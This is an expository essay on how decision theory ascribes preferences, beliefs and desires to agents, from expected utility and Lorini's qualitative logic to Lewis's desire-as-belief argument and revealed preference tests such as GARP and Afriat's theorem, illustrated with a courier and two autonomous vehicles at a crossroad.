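# Preference elicitation and cognitive attitudes in decision theory

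## What it means to ascribe a preference

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices relate to its beliefs and desires. It describes an agent by a ranking of options, a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a probability function, which assigns a number to how likely the agent thinks each state of the world is. Economists, psychologists and philosophers usually elicit the ranking first, by watching what the agent chooses, asking it questions or offering it bets, and then calculate the two functions from it. They disagree about whether the results describe states of the agent's mind or only summarise what the agent does.

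Suppose a courier, which may be a person or a program, can deliver a parcel today, deliver it tomorrow, or never deliver it. An observer reports that the courier prefers today to tomorrow. The observer may mean that the courier chose today when it could have chosen tomorrow, or that it would choose today if it had both options, even if it has never had both. The observer may instead be repeating what the courier told a customer, or may mean that the courier considers delivery today better, whatever it ends up doing.

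An agent's choices, its ranking of the options and its stated preferences can differ. A courier whose van has broken down delivers tomorrow but may still rank delivering today higher. A courier that wants to seem obliging tells every customer "today" but delivers the next day. The spoken answer is also ambiguous because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), an observer can treat it either as another piece of behaviour or as the agent's report on its own mind.

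Specialists also use "preference" in different senses. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, finds that decision theorists usually mean either a disposition to choose or a judgement that one option is more worthy of choice, while many economists mean the choice actually made. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends the evaluative reading for economics as well, on which a preference is an agent's judgement that one thing is better than another, all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) replies that economics needs no explicit definition of this kind. The formal definitions are the same on every reading, so they come first.

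### The preference relation

A preference relation ranks options in pairs. The notation A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and leaves open whether the ranking is mental or behavioural. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The agent is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, when both hold.

Theorists commonly impose two conditions on the relation. Completeness requires that for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Together they put all the options in a single order from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each of the courier's three pairs of outcomes can be ranked in three ways (one side higher, the other side higher, or a tie), which makes 27 complete patterns, but only 13 of those are transitive.

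How demanding completeness is depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if preferences are dispositions to choose, completeness is satisfied almost automatically, because the agent must do something and whatever it does counts as its choice. If preferences are judgements, there may be gaps. Thoma gives the case of someone who has lived in Germany all her life and has never asked herself whether she would rather live in Nebraska or in Wyoming. She prefers neither, but she is not indifferent either, because indifference would be a judgement and she hasn't made one. An observer who looks only at dispositions cannot tell indifference from the absence of a judgement. Many decision theorists therefore weaken completeness, requiring only that the gaps could be filled without violating the other conditions.

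Transitivity fails when preferences form a cycle. A courier might rank delivering today above delivering tomorrow, tomorrow above never, and never above today. A dispatcher could then charge it a small fee for each switch from never to tomorrow, from tomorrow to today, and from today back to never, and then begin again. Philosophers call this the money pump, and many of them take it to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. The argument works only if some fee is always small enough to make the next switch worthwhile, however much the courier has already paid.

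### What an agent can rank

So far the courier has ranked outcomes, the results it ends up with. It can also rank lotteries, which give each outcome a known probability, such as an 80 per cent chance of delivery today and a 20 per cent chance of no delivery. Most real decisions come without stated probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage handled these cases with acts, which he defined as functions from states of the world to outcomes. For example, taking the mountain road leads to delivery today if the pass is open and to no delivery if it is closed. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey ranked propositions instead. The courier can believe "the parcel arrives today" to some degree and can also want it to be true, so in Jeffrey's theory belief and desire have the same objects.

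The choice between these frameworks affects how much of an agent's preferences an observer could ever see. Savage's theory requires an agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, including an act that gets the parcel delivered today even when every road is under water, an option no courier has. People also have ordinary preferences about things they can't choose. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, for example, Marty would rather that no hurricane struck Puerto Rico.

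The description of an option also has to include everything about it that matters to the agent. Someone may have no fixed preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer", because it depends on the circumstances. Fuller descriptions remove this instability but create another problem, which Thoma sets out. Suppose the courier's outcome "today" is split into "today, when the alternative is tomorrow" and "today, when the alternative is never". The courier's preferences are then no longer circular, so they don't violate transitivity. If an observer may always redescribe outcomes this way, transitivity rules out no behaviour. There must therefore be some limit on how finely options are described, and that limit cannot come from the choices themselves. John Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only when it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other.

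### Utility, credence and expected utility

A utility function assigns numbers to options or outcomes to reproduce a preference relation under a stated rule. The simplest rule is that the higher-ranked option gets the higher number. If the courier ranks today above tomorrow and tomorrow above never, then 1, 0.6 and 0 will work, and so will 100, 3 and −7, because only the order of the numbers matters under this rule.

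Uncertainty brings in credence, an agent's degree of belief, which decision theorists model as a probability between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence in the state that leads to it:

EU(A) = Σₛ p(s) · u(A(s))

Here s ranges over the states of the world, p(s) is the agent's credence in s, and A(s) is the outcome of act A in that state. Expected utility theory requires an agent to prefer acts with higher EU to acts with lower EU. Suppose the courier has two routes.

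| | Pass open | Pass closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain road | Delivered today | Never delivered |
| Valley road | Delivered tomorrow | Delivered tomorrow |

With utilities of 1 for today, 0.6 for tomorrow and 0 for never, and a credence of 0.7 that the pass is open, the mountain road has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The valley road has 0.6, so the courier should take the mountain road. If the utility of tomorrow were 0.8 instead, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the valley road would have the higher expected utility. The choice therefore depends on more than how the courier ranks the three outcomes, and an observer cannot work out the utilities from that ranking alone.

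The same table shows why a choice of route is poor evidence of preferences over outcomes. A courier that takes the valley road, which gets the parcel there tomorrow, may still much prefer delivery today but think the pass is probably closed. If the courier maximises expected utility, with utility 0 for never delivering and 1 for delivering today, its choice shows only that its credence in an open pass is no higher than its utility for delivery tomorrow. It could choose the valley because it is pessimistic about the weather or because it hardly minds a day's delay.

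A representation theorem proves that preferences meeting certain conditions can be reproduced by numbers combined under a rule such as expected utility. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey sketched the first such theorem in 1926, as part of a method for measuring degrees of belief from what a person would choose in hypothetical bets. By 1929, in the note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he had given up his psychological reading of these probabilities and took them to express a consistency condition. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, and so dropping "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how preferences between lotteries determine a utility function that represents more than the order of an agent's preferences. Buchak explains in *Decision Theory* that their result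 is appealing because an observer can work out an agent's utilities from pairwise preferences even if the agent could not report them by introspection.

### Attitude, disposition and choice

The readings of the courier's preference involve a cognitive attitude, a disposition to choose, and an observed choice. A cognitive attitude is a belief-like or desire-like state of an agent, such as evaluating today as better than tomorrow (some writers use the term only for belief-like states). A disposition to choose is a fact about what the agent would do if it had certain options. An observed choice is a recorded event that happened at a particular time. What the courier says is further evidence about the attitude and the disposition, to the extent that we trust it.

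Buchak describes a woman who generally gets up at seven to go for a run but occasionally sleeps through her alarm. Most people would still say that she prefers to exercise in the morning, because they interpret her preferences as a whole rather than judging each morning separately. Here the observed choice, if oversleeping counts as one, differs from both her disposition and her attitude. Suppose instead that she wakes up every day, switches off the alarm and stays in bed, but still sincerely believes, on reflection, that the run would have been better. Her disposition is now to stay in bed, while her attitude still favors the run. On the evaluative reading, she prefers the run and acts against her preference every morning. On the dispositional reading, that description makes no sense, and she prefers to stay in bed even though she habitually speaks well of running.

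The evaluative reading seems to me the more natural account of this woman, but it has a cost.

 An observer can no longer read her preference off her mornings, however many of them the record covers.

The dispositional reading has its own trouble with options that no one could face together. Thoma borrows an example from Broome: "an orange" and "an apple when the alternative is a banana". Nobody can choose between these, because the second is available only when the alternative is a banana, and here the alternative is an orange. The courier likewise cannot choose between "delivery today" and "delivery tomorrow when the only alternative is never". Completeness requires a ranking of such pairs, but it is unclear what disposition could provide one.

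### From evidence to attitudes

To say what the courier believes and desires, an observer has to infer a preference relation from the evidence, represent that relation with numbers, and interpret the numbers as attitudes. Thoma identifies an assumption behind each step.

To infer a preference relation from choices, the observer must assume that the agent's choices reflect its preferences, at least most of the time. Suppose the courier picks tomorrow when it can deliver today or tomorrow, but picks today when "never" is also on the list. These choices look inconsistent, but perhaps the dispatcher lists "never" only when the customer is about to cancel, which gives the courier a good reason to hurry. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.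 The observer therefore needs some idea of what the courier is trying to achieve before inferring a ranking from its choices, even if the record is long and tidy.

If an agent's preferences satisfy the conditions of a representation theorem, a utility function can be derived from them mathematically. Whether they do is an empirical question. A courier with circular preferences has no utility function, while one with gaps in its ranking may have many, since each way of filling the gaps can yield different numbers. Thoma adds that the conditions must not be ones that people usually fail to meet, or the method will make most people unintelligible.

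The last step requires that the calculated utilities and probabilities match the agent's actual desires and beliefs. No representation theorem establishes this, because such a theorem shows only that an observer can represent the agent as maximising expected utility, and other representations can fit the same preferences. Buchak cites Lyle Zynda's example of an agent whose preferences exactly match those of an expected utility maximiser, even though the agent's beliefs violate the laws of probability and the agent does not maximise expected utility relative to them. According to Thoma, the most promising answer is to find independent reasons to think that agents have probabilistic beliefs and maximise the expected satisfaction of their desires. Behaviourists about preference see no need for the last step because they hold that preferences only redescribe actual or possible choices, but mentalists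 need it because they hold that preferences are mental states that help to cause choice.

An ascribed utility can predict an agent's choices without showing how the agent makes them. Suppose a courier program follows one rule: take the mountain road if the forecast gives the pass a better than 60 per cent chance of being open, and otherwise take the valley road. The mountain road means delivery today if the pass is open and never if it is closed, while the valley road means delivery tomorrow. An observer who treats the forecast as the program's credence and records its choices under many forecasts will calculate a utility of 0.6 for delivery tomorrow, on a scale from 0 for never to 1 for today. That number will predict every route the program chooses, but it will predict equally well the choices of a courier that weighs the three outcomes and arrives at the same threshold.

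## Belief, desire and preference as modelled attitudes

So far we have derived the courier's utilities and credences from its choices. Many logicians and philosophers instead start by specifying what an agent believes and wants, define its preferences from that, and then ask what it will do.

Researchers use "cognitive attitude" in different senses. In the logic of artificial agents, the term covers both beliefs and desires. Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, divides cognitive attitudes into epistemic ones, such as knowledge and belief, and motivational ones, such as desire and preference. De Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024) use the term in the same broad sense in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)*, and also call the motivational attitudes conative. Many philosophers reserve "cognitive" for belief-like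 states. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, call beliefs cognitive attitudes and desires emotive ones. The claim that a desire is a cognitive attitude is trivial in the broad sense but controversial in the narrow sense, in which David Lewis believed he had refuted it.

### Two orderings of the same worlds

Lorini starts with a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things could be. At any one world the agent envisages some of them, namely those it cannot tell apart from the world it is in. It ranks these worlds twice, once by how plausible they are and once by how desirable they are. Both rankings are complete and transitive, with ties allowed, and neither contains any numbers, because Lorini's theory is meant for agents that cannot put probabilities on events or utilities on outcomes. He defines the attitudes as follows:

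- The agent knows A if A is true in every world it envisages.
- It believes A if A is true in all the most plausible of those worlds.
- It desires A if A is false in all the least desirable of them.
- It strongly desires A if every world where A is true is more desirable than every world where A is false.

Belief depends on the top of the plausibility ranking, while desire depends on the bottom of the desirability ranking. Lorini reasons that an agent feels no attraction to the least desirable worlds, so desiring A means feeling at least some attraction to every world where A is true. Oddly, this means that an agent that desires A also desires "A and B", whatever B is. For example, a courier that desires delivery today also desires delivery today with the contents smashed. Belief and strong desire don't have this property.

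The plausibility and desirability rankings do not constrain each other. Lorini defends this independence as a norm for ideal agents, who do not believe things because they want them to be true. He can also describe a wishful thinker by requiring that the most plausible worlds all be among the most desirable or all be among the least desirable. Such an agent believes whatever it strongly desires unless it already believes the opposite.

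Deriving a ranking of propositions from a ranking of worlds requires a rule, because a proposition can be true in both good and bad worlds. Logicians call this derivation preference lifting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) treats it as a central part of their subject. Lorini offers two rules. An optimistic agent prefers A to B if the best A-world is more desirable than the best B-world, and a pessimistic agent compares the worst A-world with the worst B-world. Restricting either rule to the most plausible worlds gives what Lorini calls a realistic preference, the only kind of preference in his model that depends on what the agent believes.

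### The crossroad game

Lorini's example has two autonomous vehicles meeting at a crossroad. Each can continue or stop.

| | Vehicle 2 continues | Vehicle 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 continues | Collision, and both lose time | Only vehicle 2 loses time |
| Vehicle 1 stops | Only vehicle 1 loses time | Both lose time, no collision |

Each vehicle strongly desires not to lose time and not to collide. These two desires determine most of vehicle 1's desirability ranking. Passing while the other vehicle waits ranks highest, the two outcomes in which vehicle 1 stops rank in the middle, and collision ranks lowest. The two desires do not yet determine whether vehicle 1, when it stops, prefers that the other vehicle pass or stop too.

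Vehicle 1 therefore desires to lose time while vehicle 2 drives past, because that outcome is not among the worst. It does not strongly desire that outcome. "Desire" in Lorini's basic sense is thus much weaker than the English word and closer to "would not mind".

If vehicle 1 considers all four outcomes, it prefers to continue if it is an optimist, because continuing has the best possible result, and to stop if it is a pessimist, because continuing also has the worst. Beliefs can remove this disagreement. If vehicle 2 stops in all the worlds that vehicle 1 finds most plausible, both the optimist and the pessimist realistically prefer to continue, but if vehicle 2 continues in all those worlds, both prefer to stop.

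These attitudes alone do not determine what vehicle 1 does. Choice enters the model only at this point, as a separate function that assigns to each world the action each agent takes there. Lorini then connects choice to attitudes by defining a rational agent as one that never takes an action it realistically ranks below not taking it. Because the model does not equate preference with choice, it can also represent irrational agents, such as a vehicle that believes the other will continue, prefers to stop, and drives on anyway.

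Realistic preference can compare two actions only if the agent finds both plausible. Lorini therefore assumes that each vehicle has the same beliefs about what the other may do whether it then continues or stops, reasoning that these are the beliefs it holds just before choosing. He then proves that, for both optimistic and pessimistic vehicles, the best response is to continue if the other stops and to stop if the other continues. If both vehicles are rational and each correctly believes what the other will do, one continues and the other stops.

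Desires can change too. Suppose vehicle 1 learns that vehicle 2 is an ambulance carrying a patient. In what Lorini calls radical desire revision, vehicle 1 now ranks every world in which the ambulance loses no time above every world in which it does, and keeps its old order within each group. The outcome in which vehicle 1 waits and the ambulance passes now comes first. Yet vehicle 1's best responses stay the same, because it would still stop if the ambulance continued and still drive on if the ambulance stopped. The new desire can therefore affect its behaviour only when it is unsure what the ambulance will do. For example, if vehicle 1 is an optimist and finds all four outcomes equally plausible, it would have continued before the revision but now stops.

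### Desirability as an average

Realistic preference ignores every world that is not among the most plausible, however bad it would be. If vehicle 1 thinks it slightly more plausible that the other will stop, the collision drops out of the comparison altogether. Richard Jeffrey's theory, which ranks propositions, keeps every world and weights it by the agent's credence. *Supposition and Choice* gives the formula under the name "evidential expected value":

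Des(A) = Σ v(w) · p(w | A), summed over the worlds w in which A is true

Here v(w) is the value of world w to the agent, and p(w | A) is the agent's credence in w, supposing A is true. The desirability of A is an average of the values of the ways A could come true.

Suppose the dispatcher tosses a coin to decide which road the courier takes. As before, the courier's credence that the pass is open is 0.7, and the values of delivery today, tomorrow and never are 1, 0.6 and 0.

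| World | Credence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain road, pass open | 0.35 | 1 |
| Mountain road, pass closed | 0.15 | 0 |
| Valley road, pass open | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Valley road, pass closed | 0.15 | 0.6 |

If the pass is open, each road has a probability of one half, so the desirability of an open pass is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. For a closed pass it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The courier therefore prefers the pass to be open, although it cannot control this. If it then learns that the coin has sent it through the valley, both figures become 0.6 and it is indifferent to whether the pass is open. Learning this changes its credences but not its values for the four worlds.

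In Jeffrey's framework, an agent can be said to desire A if it prefers A to not-A, that is, if Des(A) is greater than Des(not-A). By this definition, the courier desires an open pass. Lorini similarly proves that, in his own model, an agent desires A exactly when, as a pessimist, it prefers A to not-A, provided that some envisaged worlds are least desirable.

The two theories can still differ on what an agent desires. In the example, the mountain road has a desirability of 0.7 and the valley road 0.6, so on Jeffrey's account the courier desires the mountain road. On Lorini's account the courier desires the valley road, because the single worst world, in which the parcel never arrives, is a mountain-road world. Neither account is wrong about the courier, because they use "desire" for different features of the same values. Anyone who reports that an agent desires something therefore needs to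 say which feature they mean.

*Desire Beyond Belief* notes that the value function in Jeffrey's theory is unique only up to a fractional linear transformation, which allows more rescalings than a change of zero and unit, and that this affects how far preferences can fix credences.

### Whether desire or preference comes first

Defining a desire for A as a preference for A over not-A treats preference as the more basic attitude. Hausman's view of preferences as total comparative evaluations also makes comparison central. One could instead suppose that an agent wants each thing to some degree and prefers whatever it wants more.

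A drawback of starting from preference is that the desirability of "not-A" depends on what the agent expects if A is false. Let A be "the parcel arrives tomorrow", and suppose a courier assigns a desirability of 1 to delivery today, 0.6 to delivery tomorrow and 0 to no delivery. If the courier is 90 per cent sure that a parcel that doesn't arrive tomorrow will never arrive, and otherwise expects it today, not-A has a desirability of 0.1, so the courier desires delivery tomorrow. If the two probabilities are reversed, not-A has a desirability of 0.9 and the courier no longer desires delivery tomorrow. Many people would say that the courier wants delivery tomorrow just as much in both cases, but has a better alternative in one of them.

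Defining preference in terms of desire also has a drawback if desires have no degrees. De Lima and colleagues define preference using two attitudes, being motivated by something and being demotivated by it. An agent prefers A to B if A motivates it and B doesn't, or if B demotivates it and A doesn't. When A and B both motivate the agent, the definition gives no preference between them. But many people are motivated by both coffee and tea and still prefer one to the other. To represent that preference, the theory would need degrees of desire.

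In *Preferences vs. Desires* (2015), Armin Schulz argued that neither the structure of rational choice theory nor computational efficiency settles this dispute, though both may seem to. He thought that some observed patterns in human decision making are easier to explain if preferences are basic.

The mathematics does not decide between desire and preference. Comparisons follow from strengths of desire, and a representation theorem can derive numerical strengths from enough comparisons that meet the right conditions. Efficiency does not decide between them either. Twenty outcomes require 20 strengths of desire but 190 pairwise comparisons, which seems to favour desire. But an agent that faces only a few choices in its life can manage with a few comparisons and need never work out how much it wants anything.

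Circular preferences in people's behaviour could be evidence for theories based on preference rather than desire. An agent with circular preferences cannot have a fixed strength of desire for each outcome, because no three numbers can each be greater than the next in a circle. If people really have such cycles, a theory that starts from pairwise preferences can describe them directly. A defender of desire can answer that the strengths shift depending on what the agent is comparing. This explanation fits the same behaviour, but the defender must then give up the idea that an agent wants each thing to a certain degree whatever the alternatives are. The evidence seems to me to favour preference somewhat, but it doesn't rule out desire.

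### Whether desires are beliefs

Philosophers trace to David Hume the view that beliefs and desires are different kinds of attitude and that an agent needs both to act. Anti-Humeans reply that a belief about what is good can move someone by itself. For example, a member of a hiring committee may vote for the better candidate while wishing to have the other as a colleague, apparently moved by a belief against every desire. Lewis, defending Hume, answered that some desires are cold, and that the committee member wants to hire the better candidate but feels no warmth about it.

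In two papers, *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996), Lewis tried to show that one precise form of anti-Humeanism contradicts decision theory. Write A° for the proposition that A is desirable. The desire-as-belief thesis states that an agent's desire for A equals its credence in A°:

Des(A) = p(A°)

Lewis also assumed invariance, the principle that learning that A is true does not change how much the agent desires A. Jeffrey's formula seems to support this. It already calculates the desirability of A on the supposition that A is true, so when the agent learns A, the weights p(w | A) stay as they were. If the values of the worlds stay the same too, so does Des(A). Bradley and List restate the rest of the argument in these steps:

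1. Before the agent learns A, its desire for A is p(A°).
2. After it learns A, its credence in A° is p(A° | A), so by the thesis its desire for A is now p(A° | A).
3. By invariance the two desires are equal, so p(A° | A) = p(A°). In other words, A and A° are probabilistically independent.
4. Even if they are independent now, the agent can learn something that makes them dependent. It might learn that A and A° are not both true. If both had credences strictly between 0 and 1, p(A° | A) falls to 0 while p(A°) stays above 0.

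Suppose the courier's credence that the parcel will arrive today is 0.5, its credence that this would be desirable is 0.6, and the two are independent. Its credence that both are true is then 0.3. When it learns that they are not both true, it rules out that possibility, which leaves a total of 0.7. Of this, 0.3 is its earlier credence that delivery today is desirable but won't happen. Its credence that delivery today is desirable therefore becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, and according to the thesis this is how much it now desires delivery today. If the parcel then arrives today, the courier concludes that this was not desirable, and its desire drops to 0. By invariance, its desire should have stayed at 0.43.

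Bradley and List reply that the argument relies on learning a peculiar kind of proposition. They describe each world as a pair of states, a non-evaluative one, which could cover all the physical facts, and an evaluative one, which covers the facts about what is good. They then assume that the agent's credence in a world is the product of its credences in the two states. Under this assumption, learning a purely physical fact does not change any purely evaluative belief. So if A is purely physical and A° purely evaluative, the two are independent and remain so however many physical facts the agent learns. Lewis's proposition, that A and A° are not both true, mixes physical and evaluative matters, so A and A° may not remain independent once the agent learns it.

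Bradley and List argue that invariance is no longer plausible when an agent learns something mixed. They imagine judging athletes by a decathlon, where the evaluative question is how much each event should count. An athlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump will prefer worlds in which jumping counts for more. If she learned that she was going to run the 100 metres well, she might prefer the opposite. When what is true and what is desirable are correlated, we should expect an agent's evaluations to change as it learns.

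These three claims cannot all be true: the desire for A always equals the belief that A is desirable, learning A never changes the desire for A, and A is sometimes correlated with its own desirability. A Humean rejects the first claim, while an anti-Humean can keep it by rejecting either of the other two.

This defeats Lewis's claim to have found a contradiction in every non-trivial case, but the surviving thesis is narrower than it first appears. Whether delivery today is desirable depends on a physical fact, namely what is in the parcel. "Delivery today is desirable" is therefore not a purely evaluative proposition, and the courier ought to change its credence in that proposition when it learns that the parcel contains medicine. Bradley and List themselves think the thesis is least objectionable when it applies only to complete specifications of the non-evaluative facts, which are more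 specific than anything people desire in everyday life.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) attack invariance more directly, arguing in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that it is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory that Lewis used. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a certainty is usually set at zero. Once the courier learns that the pass is open, the desirability of an open pass must therefore be zero, whatever it was before. According to *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, both Jeffrey and James Joyce accepted a thesis that implies invariance. If so, Jeffrey did not see the conflict. But rejecting invariance does not rescue every form of desire-as-belief, since Stefánsson and Bradley also refute some versions without assuming it.

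Other anti-Humeans have tried changing the decision theory. Jeffrey's formula treats A as news, whereas causal decision theory evaluates A by what would happen if it were made true. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek argued in 1997 that Lewis's objections fail if one defines desire causally. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replies that versions of the argument return under some formulations of causal decision theory, and that the formulation that blocks them is objectionable for other reasons.

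In *Desire, belief and expectation*, John Broome (1991) proposes the weaker thesis that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. This allows for degrees of goodness. If delivery today would be very good with probability 0.1 and worthless otherwise, the courier can desire it more than something certain to be slightly good. The thesis is consistent with decision theory, and Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. If he is right, it cannot settle whether desires are a kind of belief.

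### Desires built from a list of beliefs

De Lima and colleagues build an agent in which every desire comes from a belief. To keep the model compact, they give each agent a belief base, which is a list of the propositions it explicitly believes, and calculate everything else from that list. A model that lists every possible world would need about 5.5 × 10²³ of them for a card game in which four players each hold five cards from a set of 50.

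The model represents motivation with two special propositions. "Good" means that the agent gets a reward or feels pleasure, and "bad" means that it gets a punishment or feels pain. If the list contains "A implies good", the agent has an appetitive desire for A, and if it contains "A implies bad", the agent has an aversive one. A state of the world is attractive if it satisfies at least one appetitive desire, and repulsive if it realises at least one aversive desire. A proposition realistically motivates the agent if, among the states the agent thinks possible, every state where the proposition is true is attractive and at least one is not repulsive. It realistically demotivates the agent if every such state is repulsive and at least one is not attractive.

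Their example is a boy called Bob whose mother wants him to tidy his room. Bob believes that tidying makes him tired, that being tired is bad, that crepes are good and that losing television is bad. Every state he thinks possible in which he tidies is repulsive and some are not attractive, so he prefers not to tidy. His mother can threaten to take away television if he doesn't tidy, promise crepes if he does, or persuade him that tidying needn't be tiring. Any one of these removes that preference without reversing it, and any two make him prefer to tidy. With the threat and the promise, for example, leaving the mess only repels him, while tidying both attracts and repels him.

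De Lima and colleagues assume desire-as-belief instead of arguing for it, so the example does not support that view, even though everything his mother does works by changing his beliefs. They explain that they could have made the two kinds of desire separate starting points but chose a single one "for the sake of minimality". Their definitions also guarantee that a belief about reward will attract the agent. The model therefore cannot describe an agent that believes crepes would bring it pleasure but is not attracted to them, or one that is drawn to something without believing that any reward will follow.

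The beliefs on Bob's list also differ from the beliefs Lewis was discussing. Lewis's anti-Humean desires A because she believes that A is desirable, and this belief is an evaluation. Bob's belief that crepes are good is a prediction, since in the model it means that crepes will bring him a reward or pleasure. A Humean can accept the whole example and say that Bob has one desire, for pleasure without pain, and several beliefs about how to get it.

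Lewis's argument does not apply to the current model, because its beliefs have no degrees, so there is no credence in "A is desirable" to equate with a desire. De Lima and colleagues leave to future work whether conditions like Bradley and List's have a counterpart in their framework.

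## Inferring preferences from choices

Lorini and De Lima's agents come with their beliefs and desires already specified. An observer of a real agent has to start with the agent's choices and look for a ranking that would explain them. Economists call their method for doing this revealed preference theory. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) traces its growth from Samuelson's 1938 proposal into a set of tools for deriving utility functions from choices. Economists use these functions to predict what people will choose from menus, or sets of available options, that they haven't yet been observed choosing from.

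### The weak, strong and generalised axioms

The theory usually starts from purchases, because prices show what else the buyer could have had. An agent that buys a bundle of goods could have bought any other bundle that cost no more at the same prices. The observer infers that the agent ranks the bundle it bought at least as high as each of those. If the alternative was strictly cheaper, the observer infers a strict preference, because the agent could have had the alternative and some money left over.

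Samuelson's weak axiom requires that if an agent buys bundle A when it can afford bundle B, it never buys B when it can afford A. Suppose a human courier spends 8 coins on drinks on each of two days.

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 4 coffees for 8 coins | 4 coins |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 4 teas for 8 coins | 4 coins |

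On Monday, tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2, and the courier buys four coffees. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and the courier buys four teas. The other bundle was cheaper each day, so Monday's purchase reveals a strict preference for four coffees over four teas, and Tuesday's reveals the opposite. The two choices together violate the weak axiom of revealed preference.

The weak axiom compares only two bundles at a time, so it can miss a longer cycle. Suppose a second courier buys one drink a day for three days, paying 2 coins each time.

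| | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Coffee |
| Day 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Tea |
| Day 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Juice |

This courier reveals a preference for coffee over tea, then for tea over juice, then for juice over coffee. No two of the purchases violate the weak axiom. When the courier bought tea, for example, coffee cost 3 coins, more than the courier spent. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which rules out cycles of any length. Beck explains that Samuelson had been unable to derive everything ordinal utility theory implies about demand, and that Houthakker's extension made this possible.

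The strong axiom is too strict for an agent that is sometimes indifferent. If tea and coffee each cost 1 coin, and the courier buys tea one day and coffee the next, it violates the strong axiom even though it may like them equally. The generalised axiom (GARP) allows these choices because it forbids a cycle only if at least one purchase in the cycle cost strictly more than the alternative.

### Afriat's theorem

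Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 when a finite list of purchases fits some utility function. Any list fits an agent that is indifferent between all bundles, so Afriat's theorem considers only agents for whom some arbitrarily small change to any bundle would be an improvement. In the version given by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a list of purchases fits a preference relation of this kind if and only if it satisfies GARP. A list that satisfies GARP also fits a utility function that is continuous, always increases when the agent gets more of a good, and is concave, which means roughly that further units add less and less.

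The proof looks for two numbers for each purchase t: a utility uₜ, and a positive number λₜ for how much an extra coin is worth to the agent at that point. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ · (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices)

No such numbers exist for the first courier's purchases. At Monday's prices, Tuesday's four teas cost 4 coins less than Monday's purchase, so Tuesday's utility must be lower than Monday's by at least 4λ. By the same reasoning, Monday's utility must be lower than Tuesday's.

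Suppose the courier had instead bought the cheaper drink each day, eight teas on Monday and eight coffees on Tuesday. Each purchase would have cost 16 coins on the other day, so neither reveals anything about the other. Setting both utilities to 8 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities. Afriat's construction then gives a utility function for any number of teas a and coffees b:

U(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b

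This is the bundle's cost on whichever day it is cheaper. With 8 coins, the courier could not have reached a value above 8 on either day, so the function fits both purchases.

The theorem does not establish that only one function fits. Counting the cups, a + b, fits these two purchases equally well. Three teas and three coffees would have cost 9 coins on either day. Afriat's function ranks that bundle above eight teas, by 9 to 8, but the count of cups ranks it below, by 6 to 8. To predict what the courier would do with 9 coins, an economist would have to assume more about its tastes.

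Another difficulty is that drinks come in whole cups. Dziewulski and colleagues report that a utility maximiser can violate GARP when all goods come in whole units, but not when at least one divisible good is also available, even if the observer cannot see it. So a violation by the courier rules out utility maximisation only if he has a use for the coins left over.

### Afriat's efficiency index

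GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and most long records of purchases fail it. In 1973 Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how badly they fail. For a given number e between 0 and 1, an alternative counts as affordable only if it cost no more than e times what the agent spent. Lowering e removes some of the revealed preferences. The index is the highest e at which the remaining preferences satisfy GARP (strictly, the upper limit of such values), so consistent purchases have an index of 1.

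The courier in the first example spent 8 coins each day when the alternative cost 4. As long as the reduced budget, 8e, is more than 4 coins, the alternative is strictly cheaper on both days and the contradiction remains. When e is 0.5, the alternative costs exactly the reduced budget, so the courier could be indifferent between the two bundles. The index is therefore 4/8 = 0.5.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index as a measure of wasted spending. If the courier likes four teas at least as much as four coffees, it could have bought the teas on Monday for 4 coins and been no worse off. If it prefers the coffees, it could have bought those on Tuesday for 4 coins. Either way, it wasted at least half its money on one of the days. If it cares only about the number of cups, it wasted exactly half on both days,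 so there is a utility function under which the waste never exceeds half. The index does not show on which day the courier went wrong, because that depends on which drink it prefers.

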